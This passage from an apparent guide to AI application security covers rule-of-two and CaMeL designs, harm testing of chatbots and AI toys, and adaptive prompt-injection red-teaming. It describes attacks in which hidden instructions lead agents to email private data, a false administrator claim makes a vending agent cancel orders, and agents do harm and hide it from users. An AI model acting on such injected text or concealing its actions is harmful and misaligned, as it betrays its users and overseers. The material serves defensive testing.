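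Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Its maker could let it read messages only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data. The maker could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. The restrictions can change during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens private files.

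Cline's agent had all three properties. It read strangers' reports, could run commands and had access to an Anthropic key. But someone who checked only its permissions on the code might have missed B, because the route to the publishing credentials ran through the cache. The rule depends on an accurate account of what the agent can reach, and a test that assumes the model is hijacked can reveal errors in that account.

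Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical designs and gives no attack success rates. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false answers or an agent's own mistakes. It also acknowledges that the rule suits background agents poorly, because constant requests for approval would defeat their purpose.

The rule can also fail when agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which one agent reads outside email, another reads private records, and both pass text to an agent that can make payments. Each agent satisfies the rule, but the team has all three properties. The paper's solution is to trace how text can travel between the agents and apply the rule to the whole team. The garden shop would need to do the same if its review summariser could pass text to its inbox agent.

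### CaMeL

The Rule of Two removes one of the three dangerous properties. CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, lets an agent have all three but controls how they interact. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains its parts. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the outside material and extracts what the program needs, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security policies before every tool call.

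Suppose one of the shop's staff asks the agent to answer a customer's email about a delivery. The planner writes a program that takes the order number from the email, looks up the delivery date and replies to the customer. An instruction in the email to send the whole customer list elsewhere has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the email could still give somebody else's order number, so the shop needs a policy that checks whether the order belongs to the person who will receive the reply.

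The measured results are good for security and mixed for usefulness:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents, average of five models | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it | Success fell by 21.6 percentage points in a separate test |
| One agent on GPT-4o mini | 0% with CaMeL | Success fell by more than half |
| CaMeL with its policies off, on the model MiMo-v2.5 | 138 of 141 in one category | Not comparable |
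| CaMeL with its policies on | 0% | Usefulness collapsed |

The team results come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the GPT-4o mini result from *AgentSys* (2026), and the comparison of policies from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Peters-Gill and colleagues also had the policies off but recorded few successful attacks, probably because the planner blocks attacks that need an extra step, whereas only the policies can stop an attacker from changing the data in a permitted step. So a buyer who hears that a product uses CaMeL should ask which policies its maker has switched on.

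CaMeL seems to reduce usefulness less as models improve. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, the drop was 13.4 points, well below the average. But these models also had less to gain. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, and 1.5 percent of those on Fable 5 did. Most of the average improvement in security came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers caution that attackers who adapt could do better against GPT-5.5, which is the best reason to accept some loss of usefulness for a design that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

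CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed through two agents as harmless data. The coordinating agent then included it in its message to the third, which treated the message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and outside data through separate channels stopped every attack in the team test, but reduced success on ordinary tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

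No separation of this kind helps much when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that an attack got past CaMeL, with its policies off, when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly found that attacks on ten defences succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the material. "Answer questions about delivery dates" is a much safer request than "Deal with the inbox" because it specifies what kind of action the agent should take.

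Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to fit into the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) keeps the planner and reader separate for such agents but leaves out the security policies. It relies instead on redundant checks and limits on how the planner can use the reader.

The garden shop can get much of CaMeL's benefit without building all of it. One call to a model with no tools could extract the order number and choose from a short list of question types. Ordinary software could then check that the order belongs to the sender's account and send a standard reply to the address on file. Staff would handle everything else, with the model drafting answers for them to approve. To test this version, the tester would replace the model's output with one that contains another customer's order number, an invented question type, or a paragraph of text where the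 number should be. The software should reject all of them and send no email.

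## Testing the finished application for harmful answers

Most people who use the garden shop's assistant will never attack it, but some could still get a harmful answer. A customer might ask which weedkillers can go in the same sprayer, and the assistant might guess. To find such answers, the shop has to ask the finished assistant the questions customers are likely to ask, through the chat window they use, and judge the replies.

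In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test a finished application for harmful answers. The tester chooses the harms that matter, writes prompts that might cause them, runs the prompts, judges the answers and decides what score is good enough. Most of the researchers work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which tried the method on two chatbots it was about to release to the public.

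### Choosing harms and writing prompts

The harms to test for depend on the product. In an example from Goh and colleagues, an aerospace parts manufacturer may not worry about hateful content but can't tolerate wrong technical answers. For a companion chatbot on social media, the priorities are reversed. They suggest starting with published lists of AI risks and the relevant laws, then asking legal, product, technical and compliance staff to check the resulting list. Two harms need separate entries only if the organisation would deal with them differently.

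GovTech's list had three groups. The first was undesirable content, such as hate speech, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The second was legal, financial and medical advice, because people may trust a government chatbot enough to act on what it tells them. The third was political content, since Singapore expects its public service to stay out of politics. Some entries had levels of severity, so that a call for violence against a group counted as worse than an insulting stereotype. Testers can leave out whatever doesn't fit the product. For a chatbot that teaches biology, for instance, they would leave out the medical questions because the chatbot is supposed to answer them.

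The garden shop's list might instead include dangerous advice about chemicals and power tools, abusive replies to customers, and promises of refunds that the shop won't pay.

Public collections of test prompts are a poor substitute for an organisation's own. They rarely match its list of harms, and the model may have been trained on them. Goh and colleagues recommend prompts that sound like real users wrote them and that each test for one harm. The wording has to be clear, because a question about how to "beat someone" could be about winning a game. GovTech mixed questions, requests and plain statements, and included Singlish, Singapore's local form of English, because models trained mostly on Western text may miss what it implies.

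GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then produced 33,600 harder ones by applying attack templates, which are ready-made ways of disguising or reframing a request. The two sets need separate scores. The harder prompts would make up 95 percent of a combined score, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about how the application handles ordinary questions.

### Running the prompts and judging the answers

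Goh and colleagues treat the application as a black box, where the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Their tests measure the combined effect of the system prompt, the retrieved documents and any filters, each of which can change what the model refuses. To run thousands of prompts, the product's programmers give the test software a single connection to the whole application. Free tools such as Garak, Inspect and Moonshot can work this way. The connection has to include everything a customer's message passes through. If the shop filters answers in the web page, a test that bypasses the page will miss the filter.

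Judging the answers is harder. Moderation classifiers, which label text as hateful, violent or sexual, can catch openly harmful answers, but they are worse at catching answers that are acceptable in general but wrong for the product. Goh and colleagues imagine a refund chatbot that gives a kind, sensible reply to a user who mentions self-harm. A classifier would pass the reply, even if the organisation had decided, for fear of liability, that the chatbot should not discuss self-harm at all.

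In such cases the tester can count refusals instead. If a chatbot should give no investment advice, the tester only has to check that it gave none, without needing a specialist to judge whether the advice was sound. This cautious measure can protect the organisation better than the user. A customer whose dog has eaten slug pellets should be told to call a vet, and a bare refusal would leave that out. The shop should therefore write down, for each harm, what an acceptable refusal has to contain.

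A program can look for refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", or by using a classifier trained on examples. GovTech got the best results by using a language model as the judge. The same model could judge both of GovTech's chatbots, even though they responded quite differently. A language model costs more to run than a keyword search.

### How an unreliable judge distorts the score

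Goh and colleagues advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *a* the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and *b* the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The share it reports as unsafe is then:

*m* = *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*

The numbers in this table are invented. Two chatbots each answer 1,000 prompts, and the same judge flags 90 percent of unsafe answers and 5 percent of safe ones.

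| Invented example | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really unsafe | 20 | 40 |
| Unsafe answers the judge flags | 18 | 36 |
| Safe answers the judge flags by mistake | 49 | 48 |
| Total flagged | 67 | 84 |
| Reported safety score | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| True safety score | 98% | 96% |

Almost three quarters of the answers the judge flags for chatbot A are harmless, even though the judge seems accurate. Chatbot B gives twice as many unsafe answers as A, but the judge flags only a quarter more answers for B than for A. A lenient judge makes the score too high instead. If it flagged half of B's unsafe answers and no safe ones, B would score 98 percent.

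A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result with *u* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). For chatbot A this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent, which is the true share. But the correction is very sensitive to *b*. If the judge flagged 4 percent of safe answers instead of 5, the same reported score would mean that 3.1 percent of answers were unsafe. People would have to label about 1,800 safe answers to measure *b* to within one percentage point.

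For a small company, it's cheaper to have someone read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. In the example, reading A's 67 flagged answers would remove all 49 false alarms. The sample would show whether the judge was missing many unsafe answers, though it would be too small to count a few rare ones.

The shop should repeat this check for each type of harm, because a judge that recognises insults well may be poor at spotting bad advice about chemicals. If the judge's verdicts don't match people's, Goh and colleagues suggest rechecking the judge's instructions and the assumptions behind the human labels, since people can disagree about what counts as a refusal.

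### Deciding what score is good enough

The safety score is the number of safe answers divided by the number of prompts. Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark, because the acceptable risk varies too much between products. They suggest using the first results as a baseline and having people read the failures to decide whether the organisation can tolerate them.

A high average score can hide a serious problem. If 40 of 1,600 prompts concern self-harm and a chatbot fails all 40 but passes the rest, it scores 97.5 percent. The garden shop should therefore set a limit on failures for each type of harm before it sees any results. It might accept an occasional political opinion but no dangerous advice about chemicals.

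Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. The chatbot may answer the same question differently next time, the judge may have missed a harmful answer, and the prompts cover only the harms that someone thought of. A chatbot with no failures in 1,600 prompts could still fail on nearly 0.2 percent of similar questions, or almost 200 in every 100,000.

A poor score doesn't have to stop a launch either. The testers chose the prompts to cause trouble, so a chatbot that fails 10 percent of them will not harm 10 percent of its users. Goh and colleagues point out that requiring users to log in, or designing the page to discourage misuse, can reduce attempts to cause trouble. The reason for the low score also matters. If the shop's assistant fails only when someone disguises a request for rude jokes, the likely harm is an embarrassing screenshot, and the shop might reasonably launch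 it. But requiring a login won't help if the assistant gives wrong answers to plain questions about weedkiller.

The score also says nothing about whether the chatbot is useful, so the shop still needs its harmless questions to check for unnecessary refusals.

Goh and colleagues report that GovTech's tests revealed risks early enough for the teams to deal with them before release, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them. The paper is a good guide to running such a test, but it doesn't show how much safer the two chatbots became, because it doesn't give their scores or say how often the judge agreed with people.

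### Outside testers in Singapore's pilot

GovTech tested its own chatbots, while another Singaporean project, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, used outside testers. The AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 with the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), of which it is a non-profit subsidiary. The pilot's rules appear in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, which excluded experimental prototypes. The tester had to come from a different organisation than the one that built or ran the application, and had to test the application as well as the model inside it.

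According to the AI Verify Foundation, the pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. For a company planning its own tests, the most useful finding is that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to a report carried by Singapore's Economic Development Board. An automated judge can reduce the amount of reading, but someone still has to know what a wrong answer looks like in the company's line of business.

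This makes testing labour-intensive. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the pilot involved more than 100 participants from ten industries and took hundreds of hours. That is about six people for each application, more than most garden shops could spare. The pilot also led to a starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that want to test their own applications. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still matches organisations with testers.

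The 17 organisations chose to take part, and the organisers set out to learn from practitioners rather than do academic research. The pilot therefore can't show how often applications in general give harmful answers. It also aimed to help create a market for outside testing, which gave the organisers a reason to stress the need for such testing. But the finding about experts fits GovTech's experience, since someone has to choose the harms and check the judge.

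### Toys that gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation

Outsiders can also test a product without its maker's cooperation by buying it. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, did this with four AI toys for its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet.

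The researchers talked to the toys as a user would. They asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Where a toy had an age setting, they set it to five for much of the testing.

| Toy | Model | Dangerous objects | Mature topics in short conversations | Mature topics in long conversations |
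|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a rocket unrelated to xAI's model | Unclear, but Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive data | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot | Unclear | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually suggested asking an adult | Remembered only a few prompts at a time |
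| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

The toys failed in ordinary conversation, when the researchers asked plain questions without forged messages or hidden instructions. The researchers did bring up sexual topics on purpose and sometimes persisted, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask in the same way. But a young child could easily ask where the knives are, and Kumma also introduced sexual subjects that the researchers had not mentioned. The toys' answers varied between conversations, and the report gives examples without failure rates, so the table can't show how often a child would hear such things.

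The answer about knives would probably have passed any test of GPT-4o alone, because an adult who asks where people keep knives should get an answer. The answer becomes dangerous only when the user is a child. FoloToy knew children would use its teddy bear and could have included the question in its tests.

The sexual conversations had a different cause. In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. The weakness is in the model, but a toy maker can limit its effect. Miko 3 kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which may have made it less engaging but gave conversations little chance to drift.

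A test that sends one question at a time could have missed this problem, because in short conversations Kumma usually steered away from mature topics after giving a little information. Goh and colleagues plan to add longer conversations to their method. A toy maker could ask the same question at the start of a conversation, after ten minutes and after an hour, then compare the answers.

Testing Miko 3 through its microphone also revealed a fault that typed prompts would have missed. The toy sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher told it to dance, it described how players celebrate in the game. The maker should also test every setting a customer can choose. Kumma's owners could switch to other models, and with one from Mistral, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

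These toys' answers would have been hard for a simple judge to score. Grok often refused by saying that it wasn't sure, and Miko 3 often did so by suggesting that a grown-up could explain better. A search for "I cannot" would miss both kinds of refusal. Kumma sometimes told the user to ask an adult but also said where to find the knives in the same answer, which a careless judge might count as a refusal.

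### What the companies did

OpenAI told PIRG that it does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but toy companies were building the models into products for younger children. When PIRG asked about this before publishing, OpenAI cited its usage policies, which require companies to keep minors safe. It also said it gives those companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toy makers had to use the tools.

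PIRG's report came out in mid-November 2025, when the bear was already on sale. Within about a week, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, so its maker had fixed the worst fault. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo had promised a detailed review after its bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025, but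 PIRG judged any changes the company had made to be insufficient.

Other testers found similar problems. The advocacy group Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). NBC News tested a plush cat sold for children as young as three and heard it describe massacres and sexual violence (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). None of these groups tried to test a random sample of toys, so their results don't give a failure rate for the whole market.

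*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, Amazon had removed a number of AI toys and was requiring brands to get approval before selling them. California and New York had passed temporary bans on some of these toys, due to start in 2027. Amazon removed Miko's products, although PIRG had found improvements in the Miko 3. Miko told Newsweek that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests. A retailer deciding whether to approve the robot should ask how long the test conversations lasted, whether the testers spoke or typed, and how often people agreed with the judge before relying on that claim.

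## Using attackers who adapt, and counting their successes

The toys gave harmful answers to people who weren't attacking them. The garden shop's support inbox also has to withstand attackers, who will rewrite a failed message and send it again, so a realistic test needs attackers who do the same. The shop also has to count their successes carefully, because an attack success rate can mean several things.

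### Why a fixed list of attacks goes stale

Static tests are easy to run and their scores are easy to compare, but they soon go out of date. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the attacks in the early published tests no longer worked on leading models. Those models may still have been vulnerable to new attacks.

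CAISI measured the difference in an experiment it published in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, free test software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a workplace chat and a bank. In each scenario, an agent doing an honest task for its user comes across an attacker's instruction. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

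Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. Holding tasks back matters because an attack can fit one task so closely that it fails on every other. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a product to attack it successfully.

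The model was the same in both tests, so the 11 percent score mostly showed how well it handled old attacks. AgentDojo's list of harms was also out of date. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing AgentDojo and adding three goals it lacked: running an attacker's program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. They often got the agent to do all three.

Defences can look good for the same reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of the defences in more than 90 percent of test cases.

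Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed attacks, scored the target's responses, kept the most promising attempts and used them to propose better ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

| Type of defence | Example | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Over 95%, compared with about 1% for a static test |
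| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for a static test |
| A separate program that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate program that detects attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The last row shows that keeping MELON's method secret helped little. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The automated attacker got past it in 76 percent of cases without knowing how it worked.

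Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. They set no strict limit on computing power, and an attacker trying to get past a detector could see its confidence score, which a real product should hide. The figures therefore don't predict how often attackers would succeed against a product that uses one of these defences. The researchers accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. But a buyer should ask what the attackers in a vendor's tests knew about the defence and how long they tried to break it, since a low attack success rate means little without that information.

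### What the public competitions found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with model developers and the American and British AI security institutes. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

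The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Each gave the attacker control of part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harm and then hid it from the user. In one, for the attack to count, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

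Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate until the end of testing. People could contribute without being unusually persistent, but a few skilled attackers had a disproportionate influence on the results.

The rates are lower than they would otherwise be because an attack counts as a success only if the model also hides the harm. Opus 4.5 met the conditions on its final answer in only about a quarter of the attempts where it carried out a harmful action, so it did the harm in roughly 2 percent of all attempts. The 2 percent figure is more relevant for an agent that sends emails with nobody watching, because there is no user to deceive.

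Dziemian and colleagues then saved 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all the models. The 44 saved attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

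CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern. Because of it, the garden shop could get a misleadingly good score if it tested an expensive model with attacks developed on a cheap one. Attacks that had beaten a more robust model would be a harder test, if the shop could get them. The exact transfer rates are less certain, because only 44 of the saved attacks came from Opus and participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another.

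An earlier, larger competition had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or about 3.3 percent, succeeded. Gray Swan gives success rates of 1.47 to 6.49 percent for individual models. In a talk about the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said 15 to 50 percent of attacks also worked on other models.

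Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection competition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan opened its largest competition, with $300,000 in prizes, in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that fewer people are able and willing to take part as models have improved and attacks have become more technical. In 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day, and the leading competitor was a lawyer from Melbourne.

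Recent models resist attacks saved from these competitions much better. Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1 percent against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the saved attacks are now a fixed list, however inventive they were at first.

### AI attackers and recent models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows the difference between replaying human attacks and making new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models did so well on the common tests that OpenAI learned little from them. The accompanying paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find new weaknesses.

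OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, rewarding it for successful attacks and rewarding several other models for resisting them while finishing their own tasks. As the defending models improved, GPT-Red had to find other attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this training as on the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models, far more than almost any product maker could afford.

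The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without testing it did about as well as the human competitors. GPT-5.5 did better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite. Their human competitors together broke every scenario in a selected set, while their automated search broke 69 percent. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find types of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

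They then tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. None of the old human attacks worked. GPT-Red still found new attacks that worked in the same scenarios, but it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. That figure may understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because the model had trained against the same attacker. Attacks by another company, PromptArmor, on different tasks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3 percent of cases.

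GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and practised in a simulation. In the live product, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The agent accepted a false claim that the message came from an administrator, although the machine's software could have checked which account sent it.

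In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used groups of 16 AI agents as attackers. The agents in each group worked in eight teams, shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts. Each group could try up to 320 attacks on one scenario. The target was an agent with two unrelated sets of tools, such as one for booking tutoring and one for recording health data. The attackers had to make it call a particular tool from the wrong set with the right details.

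| Target, attacked by Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

These are percentages of 100 scenarios, with many tries at each, so they can't be compared with the competition's 0.5 percent of attempts. The tests left out safeguards that Google normally puts around Gemini. The attackers also received partial credit for near misses, which would help them more than the information a real product gives away. Their goals were harmless, so a model that is suspicious of obvious crimes might do better in practice. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether the models could ignore instructions from the wrong source without relying on that suspicion.

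The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, but failed in 13 of 100 scenarios when the attacker was another copy of Argon. Zero successful attacks can therefore mean a strong target or a weak attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found the same problem with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published methods for training an AI attacker. Neither method's attacker found a successful attack against leading models, so neither had any successes to learn from.

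Product makers can't easily get the strongest attackers, since developers have good reason not to publish them. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker whose code was public and whose results they could reproduce. It broke two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's safeguards on, while a version of the team's own attacker broke six. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) points out that attackers trained against one model often work poorly on other targets, and training a new one for each model is expensive.

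### Choosing the attackers

Cost matters to the garden shop, but so does what each type of attacker is likely to miss.

| Attackers | Main costs | What they are good at finding | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's staff | Working time | Mistakes in permissions, labels and the shop's own rules | Attacks that need specialist skills, and flaws in their own assumptions |
| Outside experts | Fees, and preparing a copy they can attack | New attacks on this product, including ones that combine several flaws | Anything they don't reach in the time the shop has paid for |
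| A public competition | Prizes, judging, and a copy that strangers can attack safely | Rare and unexpected attacks, and differences between models | Weaknesses of any product that isn't in the competition |
| AI attackers | Many model calls, and a reliable way to detect success | Variations on an attack, quickly and in large numbers | Different types of attack, if they keep repeating one that works |

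Staff should start the testing, because they know what the product is supposed to do. Nasr and colleagues likewise advise the inventors of a defence to spend some time attacking it, since they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. An outside expert then brings skills the shop lacks. The researchers who found EchoLeak spent about three months on Copilot. Most shops couldn't pay for that much work, so the shop should direct an expert to the support inbox first.

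The prizes in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition came to less than $5 for each successful attack, but this leaves out the cost of building scenarios, running the platform and judging the results. Most of the successes were also against models other than the one a particular customer would be using. According to Kahn, Gray Swan also runs private competitions, where AI developers can have vetted people attack models under confidentiality agreements. A garden shop would probably gain more by reading the public results when it chooses a model and spending its money on its own product than by paying for a competition.

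AI attackers are the easiest to run again after a change, but a large number of successes can make their coverage look broader than it is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports a comparison of two AI attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of 560 tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained the model to resist each set of attacks and attacked it in new ways. The model trained on PISmith's larger set did worse, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked in its worst test, compared with 11 for the other.

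Forty tasks are too few to settle the matter, though three of the four comparisons showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute it at least partly to repetition, since an automated attacker that finds a working trick may reword it thousands of times. *AutoPI* (2026) also counts how many distinct vulnerabilities an attacker finds, and one method in its comparison found fewer than a third as many as another.

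In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading models attack agents in 21 scenarios. Together, the models found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone. The shop could ask two or three capable models from different companies to attack a copy of its inbox, if the companies' rules allow it. Each model should receive the target's replies and a clear description of what counts as success. A person should then group the successful attacks by the boundary that failed, so that 500 versions of one false claim to be an administrator count as one problem.

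### What an attack success rate counts

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 depend heavily on how attackers' successes are counted. The last two rows come from another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the figure counts | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35%, or 13 of 37 |
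| Saved attacks, mostly from other models, that worked when replayed | 2.5% |
| Success with one try at a "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Success within 100 tries at such attacks | 63% |

A vendor could cite 0.5 percent and a critic 63 percent, and both would describe the same model correctly. The shop should therefore write down the denominator before testing. For each scenario, it should record the number of tries, whether each try was new or a repeat, and how many succeeded. It can then calculate the share of tries that worked and the share of scenarios that anyone broke.

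Someone also has to check the attacks that the scoring program counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool AI judges, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. For the shop's inbox, it is more reliable to check whether the payment service received a refund request or a planted address left the copy of the product.

### Repeated tries and results of zero

The formula applied earlier to Fable 5.1's browser test gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries, each with the same chance *p* of success:

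1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

It also helps with interpreting zero successes, a result that is easy to misunderstand. If the shop makes 300 tries and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero, and the shop may have been lucky.

The highest plausible success rate is the value of *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

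| Tries, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Zero successes in 300 tries is compatible with a success rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The true rate may be much lower, but the shop can't tell from this test, and it shouldn't assume so if a success would expose every customer's address.

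The rule also assumes that the tries in the test resemble those of a future attacker. In Google's experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke none of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, so by the rule of three an attacker of the same ability would be unlikely to break more than 3 percent of similar scenarios. But the stronger attacker broke 13 percent with the same number of tries.

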